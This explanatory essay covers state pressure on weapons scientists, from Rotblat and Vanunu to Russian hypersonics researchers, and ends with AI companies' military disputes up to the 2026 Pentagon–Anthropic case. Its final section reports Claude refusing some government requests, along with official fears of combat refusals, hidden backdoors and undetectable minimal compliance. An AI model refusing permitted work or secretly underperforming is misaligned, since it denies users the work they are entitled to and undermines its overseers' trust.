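Alexander Shiplyuk directed the Khristianovich Institute of Theoretical and Applied Mechanics in Novosibirsk, where Anatoly Maslov and Valery Zvegintsev also worked. The institute studies how air behaves around objects moving at many times the speed of sound. Designers of hypersonic missiles need this research, and Vladimir Putin had been boasting about such missiles since 2018. The Federal Security Service (FSB) arrested Maslov in June 2022, Shiplyuk that August and Zvegintsev in April 2023. All three faced charges of treason.

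The accusations concerned what they had shared with foreigners. Reuters reported in May 2023 that Shiplyuk was suspected of handing over secret material at a scientific conference in China in 2017. He said the information was freely available online. According to Russian press reports, the case against Zvegintsev arose from an article in an Iranian journal.

That month their colleagues published an open letter defending all three. They wrote that the institute had repeatedly checked the men's papers and talks for restricted information and had found none. They said they no longer understood how to do their jobs, because work the state had rewarded could now put them in prison.

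| Scientist | Arrest | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Anatoly Maslov | June 2022 | 14 years, May 2024 |
| Alexander Shiplyuk | August 2022 | 15 years, September 2024 |
| Valery Zvegintsev | April 2023 | 12½ years, 2025 |

The trials were closed, so outsiders cannot check the evidence, and one of the men may have revealed a secret. But Russian law makes treason easy to allege. Since 2012 the offence has covered "consultative or other assistance" to a foreign state against Russia's security, which could describe an ordinary lecture abroad if the FSB decides that it contained a secret. The institute's own checks evidently did not protect the men.

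Stalin's police also imprisoned useful specialists, but put many of them back to work in prison design bureaus. There is no public evidence that Russia has done this with the Novosibirsk scientists. It appears to have lost the use of three leading experts in a field it considers vital. The value of their work may have led to their arrests, because scientists in a less sensitive field would have had fewer secrets to be accused of selling.

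### The Zaporizhzhia workforce

Russia tried to win over the whole workforce of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine. The plant's staff do no weapons work, but the case is a well-documented example of a state pressuring thousands of technical specialists at once.

Russian troops seized the plant in March 2022, when about 11,500 people worked there for Energoatom, the Ukrainian state company. In October Putin ordered its transfer to Russian ownership, and Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, set up a company to run it. Managers then pressed the staff to sign contracts with the new company. Russian forces detained and beat some employees, and Ukrainian officials say that Andriy Honcharuk, a diver at the plant, died after a beating in July 2022. (The Geneva Conventions limit the work that an occupying power may demand.)

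On 30 September 2022 a Russian patrol stopped the plant's director, Ihor Murashov, on his way home, blindfolded him and took him away. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had inspectors at the site, asked Moscow about him. He was free by 3 October but could not return to his post. That autumn the chief engineer, Yuriy Chernichuk, signed a contract with the Russians and became director, and Energoatom fired him as a traitor. Staff risked prosecution in Ukraine if they signed and dismissal or detention if they refused.

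Many refused or left. In February 2024 the IAEA reported that the Russian operator employed about 4,500 people and was considering another 940 applications. Some of these employees had come from Russia, and the Ukrainians had taken Russian citizenship. That month the operator also stopped letting Energoatom's remaining employees into the plant.

By refusing together, the workers gained less bargaining power than a group of their size would usually have. All six reactors had stopped generating electricity by September 2022, and a shut-down plant needs far fewer people than an operating one. Russia could also bring in operators from its own plants, some of which use the same type of reactor. Still, the shortage of experienced staff worried the IAEA and was an obstacle to restarting the reactors.

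### Youlin Chen in China

Youlin Chen, 54, is a Chinese-born seismologist from Boston who became an American citizen in 2011. He develops ways to distinguish underground nuclear explosions from earthquakes and estimate the explosions' size. The US State Department and the Air Force Research Laboratory have funded his published work on North Korea's six nuclear tests. State security officers arrested him at Beijing's airport on 5 November 2024, after he had visited family and lectured at two universities, and he was charged with espionage the following May. A Reuters report made the case public in July 2026. The Straits Times carried it as *China detains US seismologist who has studied North Korean nuclear tests*.

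Chen's wife, Yufang Rong, also a seismologist, says that Chinese officials have interrogated him more than 100 times about the seismic signatures of the North Korean tests. She says that early in his detention they made him sit on a hard stool all day, and that he has lost at least 13 kilograms. Rong has had no direct contact with him since his arrest. American diplomats see him for about half an hour a month, always with Chinese officials in the room, and his lawyer is not allowed to tell her about visits to Chen, according to The Straits Times' *Wife of US seismologist held in China says Trump will ask Xi*. It is therefore unclear how she learned the number of interrogations.

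Rong and Eric Lebson of Global Reach, a group that advises the family, suspect that China wants to use Chen's knowledge for decoupling. This means setting off a bomb inside a large underground cavity so that weaker shock waves reach the surrounding rock. In February 2026 the US government accused China of trying to hide a small test in this way on 22 June 2020. China denies that the test took place.

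Questions about North Korean tests would fit this suspicion, but they would also fit an ordinary espionage investigation of Chen, who analysed data from Chinese seismic stations with US Air Force money. China could learn much of what he knows from his papers and from the Chinese scientists who worked with him. It could not get his tacit knowledge from the papers, such as a sense of which faint signals an American analyst would take seriously. This would be useful to a country trying to hide a test, but nobody has shown that his interrogators asked about it.

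Global Reach has offered another explanation as well. Its chief investigator, Kieran Ramsey, called the case hostage diplomacy in an interview with Valerio and McCarthy, in *US expert on underground nuclear tests detained in China for 18 months*. Since June 2026 China has also held Min Zin, an American who studies the politics of Myanmar, on suspicion of espionage, and there is no weapons expertise to extract from him. (China also uses exit bans, including on some AI researchers.)

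The Chinese government has disclosed very little. According to Outlook India's *Who Is Youlin Chen?*, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the American was suspected of endangering national security and that China has no such thing as wrongful detention.

Nobody has reported that China offered Chen a job or his freedom in return for help. Unlike Kokabee, he is not known to have refused anything, and he may be answering every question. He had not stood trial by September 2026. He was still in custody in December, 25 months after his arrest, and American officials said there had been no progress, according to Hindustan Times' *China moves US scholar Min Zin to criminal detention*.

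### What outside pressure achieved

The largest campaign was for Kokabee. The APS wrote to Khamenei in 2011, and optics and photonics societies sent two joint letters. After Kokabee won the Sakharov Prize, 18 Nobel laureates in physics published an open letter on 26 September 2014, which 31 laureates eventually endorsed. The Supreme Court ordered a review of his case 15 days later. It is unclear how much the letter influenced the court, because the judges relied partly on points that Kokabee had repeatedly made in his own defence. The appeals court then upheld the sentence.

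He left prison on medical leave a month after his cancer operation, which probably did more to free him than any letter. The judiciary had rejected several parole requests while the campaign was at its height. Ghaemi and other activists hoped the medical leave was Iran's way of giving in to international pressure without losing face. Both explanations may be right, since a prisoner's death would have embarrassed Iran much more when dozens of Nobel laureates knew his name. The campaign could also have protected him from worse treatment, although this can't be verified. In the month he received parole, Iran executed Shahram Amiri, another physicist accused of espionage.

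Some of Kokabee's supporters argued that the case was harming Iran. In December 2014, 161 Iranian doctoral students and graduates around the world warned that treating professionals this way would discourage others from coming home. This argument was more practical than an appeal to mercy, because Iran needed trained physicists and many were abroad, but it did not get Kokabee released any sooner. The Novosibirsk scientists made a similar argument about young researchers, and Russian courts went on to convict all three men they had defended.

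The IAEA got Murashov released much faster, within three days. It had advantages that scientific societies lack, since its inspectors were already at the plant and its director general was negotiating with Moscow over the plant's safety. Russia also gave up little by releasing him, because it had removed him from his post.

Chen's family at first kept the case quiet to leave room for diplomacy. Three US senators took it up in December 2025, and in March 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio designated Chen as wrongfully detained, which makes his release a government priority. Donald Trump raised the case with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May. Xi promised to look into it, according to Rong, but nothing happened, and the family went public in July. Trump raised it again in September. IBTimes UK's *Republicans Urge Trump To Press Xi Over Two Jailed Americans* (2026) reported that Lebson called it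 "uncharacteristic" of China not to engage after two discussions between presidents. When the two leaders met in Shenzhen in November, an aide raised the case rather than Trump.

In May Trump had also asked Xi about Ezra Jin, a pastor who founded one of China's best-known underground churches and had been detained the year before in a crackdown on it. China let Jin join his family in the United States in July. He may have been easier to release than Chen because he knew nothing about nuclear tests. If China wants Chen's expertise or believes he is a spy, it has a reason to keep him that did not apply to Jin.

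## Leaving, public refusal and disclosure in weapons programmes

In late 1944, Joseph Rotblat decided to stop working on the atomic bomb. The US Army let him leave Los Alamos on the condition that he not tell his colleagues why. Eighteen West German physicists who publicly refused weapons work in 1957 faced almost no consequences, but Mordechai Vanunu spent 18 years in an Israeli prison for his disclosure.

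### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Rotblat, who was Polish, started working on the bomb in Liverpool in 1939 under the physicist James Chadwick. He feared that Germany would build one, and reasoned that an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using his. In early 1944 he joined Chadwick's British team at Los Alamos. Its members were supposed to be British citizens, but Rotblat refused to be naturalised because he meant to go home after the war. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, made an exception for him.

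*Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay Rotblat published in 1985, describes how he lost his reason for working on the bomb. At dinner in March 1944, Groves said that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing most of the fighting against Germany. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr talked to Rotblat about the nuclear arms race he expected after the war. Rotblat could also see how much effort the Americans needed to build the bomb, which made it unlikely that Germany would finish first. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up their bomb project, he asked to leave.

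Chadwick took the request to the head of security at Los Alamos, who showed him a thick file on Rotblat. According to the file, Rotblat planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. Agents had followed him for months. Rotblat had been visiting a woman in Santa Fe, whom the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* names as Elspeth Bobbs. He said he was only helping someone in distress. Chadwick had approved the visits, but they still broke a security rule. The agents had put dates on invented conversations, so Rotblat could easily refute them. The security chief admitted that the file was worthless.

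He still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The New York Review of Books, drawing on emails with Rotblat, reported in 2005 that officials had threatened to arrest him if he told anyone. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, Tola, whom he had left in Poland in 1939. This was partly true. A box containing his research notes and letters disappeared from the train between Washington and New York, and he never got it back. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, and the following spring he learned that the Nazis had murdered Tola.

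The cover story that Rotblat had gone home to look for his wife probably protected the project better than the spy file did, because colleagues who believed it had no reason to wonder whether they should leave too. By his account, some of those who shared his doubts wanted to see whether their calculations were right before they thought about how the bomb would be used. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work.

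Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb's development. He had been one of thousands of staff at the laboratory, where he measured the gamma rays that accompany fission. In *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, Byers (2002) notes that few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue. She also cites Groves's record of a conversation with the undersecretary of war in March 1945. Groves said he had heard no rumours of anyone flinching from using the bomb, and the two men agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to go ahead.

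### Doubts about Rotblat's account

Rotblat warned his readers in 1985 that he had left out "extraneous personal elements" that might still be important. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reported hearing Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argue that Rotblat was pushed out. In late 1944 French scientists who had worked on the project in Canada wanted to visit their old boss, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in liberated Paris. Groves objected because Joliot-Curie was a communist, and the British and American governments quarrelled over it. Brown believes Chadwick wanted to simplify matters by removing non-British members from his team.

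Chadwick also had a use for Rotblat in England. *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025) quotes Chadwick as writing that Rotblat had more experience with cyclotrons, a type of particle accelerator, than anyone else there at the time. Brown calls Rotblat's departure "far more complicated" than his own account of it, "but no less noble".

Sources disagree about when Rotblat was told that Germany was not working on a bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he said that Chadwick had told him in October 1944. His interviewer, the historian Martin Sherwin, was surprised. The Alsos mission, an American team searching for the German project, did not find its main evidence until later that autumn. Rotblat was certain of the month and said that Chadwick often heard intelligence early. The Department of Energy's *Joseph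 Rotblat* puts the conversation in November. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that his papers contradict other parts of his account.

None of this shows that Rotblat invented his motive. He may have asked to leave when it suited Chadwick to let him go, which would help explain how someone suspected of spying got out so easily. But Rotblat remembered Chadwick being unhappy about the request and warning that it would cause trouble with the Americans. Only Rotblat's word supports this account, but it is hard to reconcile with Chadwick pushing him out. Groves's remark about the Soviets can't have been decisive, because Rotblat stayed another eight months after hearing it.

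Rotblat's break with weapons work was less complete than it is usually described. According to Brown, he went on teaching nuclear physics for some years to people he knew would join the British atomic programme. He then applied for a post in medical physics at a London hospital. Chadwick told him that if he took it, he would never become a fellow of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. Rotblat took it anyway, and the society did not elect him until he was 86.

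### The Göttingen Eighteen

On 12 April 1957, eighteen leading nuclear scientists announced in West German newspapers that they would have nothing to do with atomic weapons. They included Werner Heisenberg, Max Born and Otto Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission. According to Lorenz's history of the declaration, *Protest der Physiker* (2011), all but two of the eighteen had worked on Germany's wartime uranium project.

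West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, but Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's government wanted tactical nuclear weapons for its new army. Some of the physicists had raised this with the government in private, and a group of them met the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, in January 1957. They gave up on private talks after 5 April, when Adenauer publicly described tactical weapons as little more than an extension of artillery.

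The *Göttingen Declaration* (Bopp, Born and colleagues, 1957), written mainly by the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, explained that tactical bombs were as destructive as ordinary atomic bombs and called on West Germany to give up nuclear weapons of every kind. The signers said that none of them would take part in "the production, the tests, or the application of atomic weapons", but promised to go on working on peaceful nuclear energy.

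The eighteen West German scientists who signed the Göttingen declaration in 1957 risked little because nobody had asked them to build a bomb. They had no order to disobey or contract to break, so there was nothing to prosecute. In London, The Spectator's *Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto* (1957) described part of the declaration as a hint that they would not co-operate with a German bomb project if one began. They also ran much of West German physics, and the government could hardly replace all eighteen of them at once or call them all communists. Adenauer privately considered the declaration a gift to the Soviet Union, but he faced an election in five months.

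On 17 April five of the signers, including Hahn and Weizsäcker, came to the chancellery for lunch at Adenauer's invitation. Heisenberg refused to go. Adenauer's staff had planned the seating and paired each scientist with an official for a walk in the garden. Adenauer spoke for 45 minutes, and two generals used a world map to explain the military problems of doing without nuclear weapons. Adenauer then suggested a joint statement, and his press chief, Felix von Eckardt, produced a draft that was already written.

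The scientists got some changes, but the final text left out their argument that West Germany would be safest without nuclear weapons and presented their protest as aimed at every country in the world. In return, they got only a statement from Eckardt that the army would not receive nuclear weapons for the next 18 to 24 months. Lorenz thinks the five walked into a trap, and the opposition Social Democrats complained that Adenauer's position had not changed.

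Adenauer's party, the CDU, also found a physicist to support its side, Pascual Jordan, who had helped Born and Heisenberg develop quantum mechanics. Jordan wrote a pamphlet against the declaration, and 100,000 copies were printed. He called the declaration an invitation to collective suicide and said that physicists were less competent to judge defence policy than the average newspaper reader. The CDU gave him a promising place on its candidate list, and he sat in parliament for four years without making a speech. Adenauer had wanted to recruit Weizsäcker, who declined. In September the CDU and its Bavarian sister party won 50.2 per cent of the vote.

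West Germany had promised not to make nuclear weapons three years before the eighteen physicists issued their appeal, although anniversary speeches often credit them with keeping the country from having its own. In March 1958 parliament still voted to equip the army with weapons that could carry nuclear warheads, which stayed under American control. The physicists did start a large public debate, and later protest movements looked back to them. A similar appeal in 1955, with some of the same signers, had quickly been forgotten. Lorenz attributes the difference partly to the election and to the clash with a well-known chancellor.

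The eighteen's promise not to take part might have mattered if West Germany had tried to build a bomb, but it was never tested. Strauss discussed joint nuclear weapons work with France and Italy later in 1957, but Charles de Gaulle ended the talks the following year.

*Protest of the physicists*, the English summary of Lorenz's book, concludes that moral responsibility was only one of several motives for signing the declaration, alongside concerns about science policy. The historian Alexandra Rese thinks the signers also wanted to avoid being suspected again of helping to arm Germany with atomic weapons. They mostly benefited from the declaration, which made them more famous.

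### Vanunu and Mirzayanov

Vanunu went to the press after managers at the Dimona nuclear plant laid him off in 1985. He had worked there since the 1970s, and before leaving he took about sixty photographs, some of them in an underground section that separated plutonium from reactor fuel. The Sunday Times heard about him through a freelance journalist in Sydney and brought him to London, where Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked on British nuclear weapons, questioned him at length. Vanunu's production figures implied that Israel had enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads, far more than most outsiders had estimated.

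Israeli agents abducted Vanunu before the Sunday Times published his story. On 30 September 1986 a woman who called herself Cindy persuaded him to fly with her to Rome, where agents drugged him and put him on a ship to Israel. The story ran on 5 October, but Israel did not admit it was holding him until November. In December he wrote details of his abduction on his palm and pressed it against the window of a police van for reporters to see. In March 1988 a court in Jerusalem convicted him of treason and aggravated espionage and sentenced him to 18 years.

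He served the full sentence, more than 11 years of it in solitary confinement. When he came out in April 2004, the authorities barred him from leaving Israel or talking to foreigners without permission. They renewed the restrictions year after year and jailed him again for breaking them.

Vil Mirzayanov disclosed a secret weapons programme in Russia and spent only a few weeks in custody. He was a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet chemical weapons, and his job was to make sure that foreign spies could not detect traces of its work. He knew that the institute had developed a new family of nerve agents, the Novichoks, and had continued the work while Moscow was negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. His first newspaper article, in October 1991, attracted little attention, but he lost his job over it. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, published a second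 article in Moscow News. The security ministry arrested Mirzayanov the next month for disclosing state secrets.

| | Vanunu | Mirzayanov |
|---|---|---|
| Published | London, October 1986 | Moscow, September 1992 |
| Disclosed | Photographs and production figures | The existence of new nerve agents, without their formulas |
| Charge | Treason and aggravated espionage | Disclosing state secrets |
| Trial | Closed; convicted in 1988 | Closed; case dropped in March 1994 |
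| Time in custody | About 18 years | A few weeks, in two periods |

The secrecy laws in the two countries were very different. Israel had a settled statute, and Vanunu had signed an undertaking to keep Dimona's secrets. He said that he wanted Israelis to know what their government was doing, but the judges did not accept this as a defence. The case against Mirzayanov relied on unpublished lists of what counted as a state secret. Russia had no published law on the subject until 1993, after his article appeared, and its new constitution, adopted that December, barred the use of unpublished rules that affected citizens' rights. (Neither man could rely on the kind of law that now protects some disclosures.)

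Mirzayanov and Vanunu were both tried behind closed doors, so secrecy alone doesn't explain why their cases ended differently. When Mirzayanov's trial opened in January 1994, he refused to take part in closed hearings, and the court jailed him for several weeks. This drew more attention to the case, and in March the prosecutors dropped it, saying they had found no crime. Many Russian journalists had supported him at a time when the security services were weak and unpopular. Vanunu had much less support in Israel, where many people regarded him as a traitor.

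Publicity abroad did not protect Vanunu either. A major British newspaper ran his story on its front page, and people in several countries campaigned for years to free him, but no government with influence over Israel pressed hard for his release. The United States preferred not to discuss Israel's arsenal, and Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Vanunu had not exposed a breach of it.

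American scientists and politicians took up Mirzayanov's cause, and the US ambassador in Moscow publicly questioned why Russia was prosecuting him. The United States had its own interest, because Russia had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 and the United States was helping to pay to destroy Russia's chemical weapons. It is impossible to say whether this pressure or the new constitution did more to end the case. Either might have failed a few years earlier or later, and neither helped the hypersonics scientists whom Russian courts convicted of treason in the 2020s.

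Neither disclosure stopped the programme it exposed. Israel still refuses to confirm that it has nuclear weapons. Despite Mirzayanov's warning, the member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichoks to its lists of controlled chemicals only in 2019, the year after someone used one to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. Mirzayanov moved to the United States in the 1990s.

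### Pasechnik and Alibek

Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek, senior officials in the Soviet biological weapons programme, disclosed nothing until they had left the country. Both worked for Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug maker. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its work on them.

Pasechnik directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. During an official trip to France in October 1989, he contacted the British embassy in Paris, and British intelligence took him to London. Western analysts had suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention but had not realised how large the programme was. Pasechnik told them that its scientists had made antibiotic-resistant plague.

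The British and American governments did not make Pasechnik's claims public at first because they did not want to damage Mikhail Gorbachev, but they pressed him privately in 1990. Soviet officials denied everything but let a British and American team visit four sites in January 1991. Their hosts wasted time and hid what they could, but the visitors saw enough equipment to conclude that Pasechnik had been telling the truth.

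One of the hosts was Biopreparat's second-in-command, Alibek, then known as Kanatzhan Alibekov. In his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), he says he had believed the United States had a secret programme like his own. In December 1991 he visited American sites with a Soviet team and found only abandoned buildings and civilian research. He resigned soon afterwards and moved to the United States in 1992. Rotblat had also justified his work by pointing to an enemy's programme and left after learning there wasn't one. But Rotblat had worked on the bomb for about five years, whereas Alibek had spent about 17 developing biological weapons and, by his own account, had made a more potent form of anthrax.

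Pasechnik's information probably achieved more than Alibek's because it came first and inspectors could check it on site. It gave Britain and the United States grounds to demand visits and put pressure on Moscow that outlasted the Soviet Union. In April 1992 Boris Yeltsin banned the work by decree, and that September Russia agreed with the two governments to allow further visits. Alibek left Russia after the decree, but he had been near the top of the organisation and could describe all of it, including the production of anthrax and smallpox by the ton. He testified to Congress in 1998, when the United States was increasing its spending on defences against biological attack. Other specialists doubted some of his most alarming claims, such as work on combining the smallpox and Ebola viruses, and his later career in biodefence gave him an interest in the threat being taken seriously.

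Pasechnik and Alibek, unlike Vanunu, took their information to governments that wanted to act on it and could accuse Moscow of breaking a treaty it had signed. But the visits stopped in the mid-1990s, and Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

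## Military demands on AI developers and the response of their staff, 2018–2026

Engineers who have objected to military uses of AI since 2018 have been able to resign, whereas Vladimir Pasechnik had to defect to leave biological weapons work. Governments have mostly pressured the companies, and nobody in the United States is known to have gone to prison for refusing to build military AI. The staff have mainly argued with their employers about what to sell and to whom.

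### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google became a subcontractor on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used machine learning to pick out vehicles, people and buildings in drone video. Most Google employees learned of the work in early 2018, and the news site Gizmodo made it public that March. Google said its software only flagged images for human analysts to review. Critics inside the company answered that the same analysis could help the military choose whom to bomb.

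In 2018 Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and to promise that Google would never build warfare technology. More than 3,000 employees had signed the letter by the time it reached the press in April, and about a dozen people resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that violated international norms. He added that Google would keep working with the armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

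Giving up Maven cost Google little. It had told staff the contract was worth about $9 million, though leaked emails showed that executives hoped it would bring in much more later. Google also depended on engineers who could easily find jobs elsewhere. But the military soon found other contractors, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, came to supply Maven's main software. In 2024 an American official told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

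Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025. The pledge was company policy, so nobody outside Google could enforce it. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should work with governments to support national security. Competitors had already relaxed their own rules. OpenAI, for example, had removed its general ban on military use in January 2024. Google's staff also had less influence than in 2018. In April 2024 the company dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and that year some 200 DeepMind staff signed a letter against military contracts without getting them cancelled.

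### Microsoft's Israeli contracts

Microsoft fired several of the employees who protested against its sales to the Israeli military. In April 2025 Ibtihal Aboussad, a software engineer, interrupted the company's fiftieth-anniversary event and accused its head of AI of profiting from war. Microsoft dismissed her, and told a second protester, who had already resigned, to leave at once. In May it fired an engineer who had interrupted a speech by the chief executive. That month it announced that an internal and an external review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It admitted, however, that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

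In August 2025 the Guardian, working with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Protesters then occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the company fired four employees for taking part in that sit-in or other protests on its campus. On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report and had switched off some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Its other contracts with the ministry continued.

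Microsoft said it had dismissed employees for breaking its rules, and several of them had disrupted events. But the company changed its conduct only after a Guardian report that drew on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources inside the company and Israeli intelligence. Disclosure seems to have influenced Microsoft more than open protest did. Its president, Brad Smith, credited the Guardian, though the protests may have made the report harder for the company to ignore.

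### What the Pentagon demanded of Anthropic

In these earlier disputes staff wanted a company to refuse a military customer, but in Anthropic's case the company itself refused, and the government punished it. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had not treated these terms as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

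That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" clause. Meanwhile, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, was exchanging draft wording by email with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

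Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors, and that vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and everyone affiliated with it, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

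The first threat implied that Claude was dangerous, and the second that it was essential. An official could believe both, since an essential product can have an unreliable supplier, but forcing that supplier to make the product would do little to make the supplier more reliable.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the military. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was not helpful during the phase-out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and that the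 company must keep serving the department for up to six months.

The formal designation followed in letters dated 3 March. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company.

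### The government's case

The government's main argument is that it, not its suppliers, should decide which lawful operations the military conducts. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws on surveillance and war, and the courts can enforce them, but nobody elected Amodei. A supplier that can forbid one lawful operation can forbid others later, and the next supplier may have different politics. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that control of the military belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company" (CGTN, 2026).

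In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. Anthropic had offered this as flexibility, but a commander might reasonably see it as having to ask a company's permission in the middle of a battle.

The department also said it had no interest in either use Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, pointed out that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and said the military did not want autonomous weapons operating without human involvement. The department still objected to having any limit set by a private contract, and a concession to one vendor would have encouraged the others to ask for their own.

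Its second argument was that officials could not be sure Claude would work when they needed it, and that a refusal in combat could cost lives. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of values and to refuse some tasks, and in 2025 a commercial version turned down requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A dispute over an overseas operation followed. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a software contractor. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), citing media reports in the case file, identifies the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026.

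The problem extends to contractors, because the department relies on whatever tools they use to build its weapons. Michael made this point on CNBC in November, saying that Anthropic's terms barred weapons development and asking who else was in the department's supply chain, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He seems to have been wrong about the terms, since Anthropic allowed weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to RedState's account of the appeal ruling.

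### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision, and that its makers were well placed to know this. It also thought surveillance law was out of date, because AI can combine information about Americans on a scale that legislators never considered. Restricting the military to "lawful" uses might therefore still allow a great deal of surveillance. The company said its proposals were based on its knowledge of how its models fail and were not a judgement on how the military ran its operations.

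Anthropic told the department it was free to buy elsewhere and repeatedly offered to help with the transition. At the appeal hearing in May, the company's lawyer said that if the model did not meet the government's needs, the government could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

This answers much of the argument about who decides, because a company that declines to sell something has not taken command of the army. It doesn't fully answer the point about contractors, since the department could end its own purchases and still depend on Claude through a contractor that designs missiles. That is a good reason to keep Claude out of military contracts, but it can't justify Hegseth's order that contractors stop all commercial activity with Anthropic. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War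 Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers told the court contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department, and did not defend the order in that form.

Anthropic answered doubts about its reliability partly on technical grounds. The department tests each model before using it, and once a model is running on military systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. Michael's memo recommending the designation had warned of hidden backdoors. The government later dropped that claim, but told the court that Anthropic might secretly train its moral views into a model before delivery. It was worried about a kind of minimal compliance that it could not detect, a difficulty Saddam Hussein also had with his scientists. Judge Rita Lin pointed out in the California case that if the department really feared this, a signature on its contract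 would not have reassured it.

### Two courts, two answers

The government had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so two courts reviewed largely the same facts and both sides could claim a victory.

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date and result | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government, 2–1 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
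| Finding on motive | Punishment for public criticism | Response to a refused contract term |
| Effect | Blocks the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott | Keeps Claude out of the department's systems and contracts |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Nobody in the department had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public, and Trump and Hegseth announced the punishments the day after Amodei's statement. In their posts, they attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology. In his memo, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. Lin accepted that the department may choose any supplier, but ruled that it could not use national security to punish a critic.

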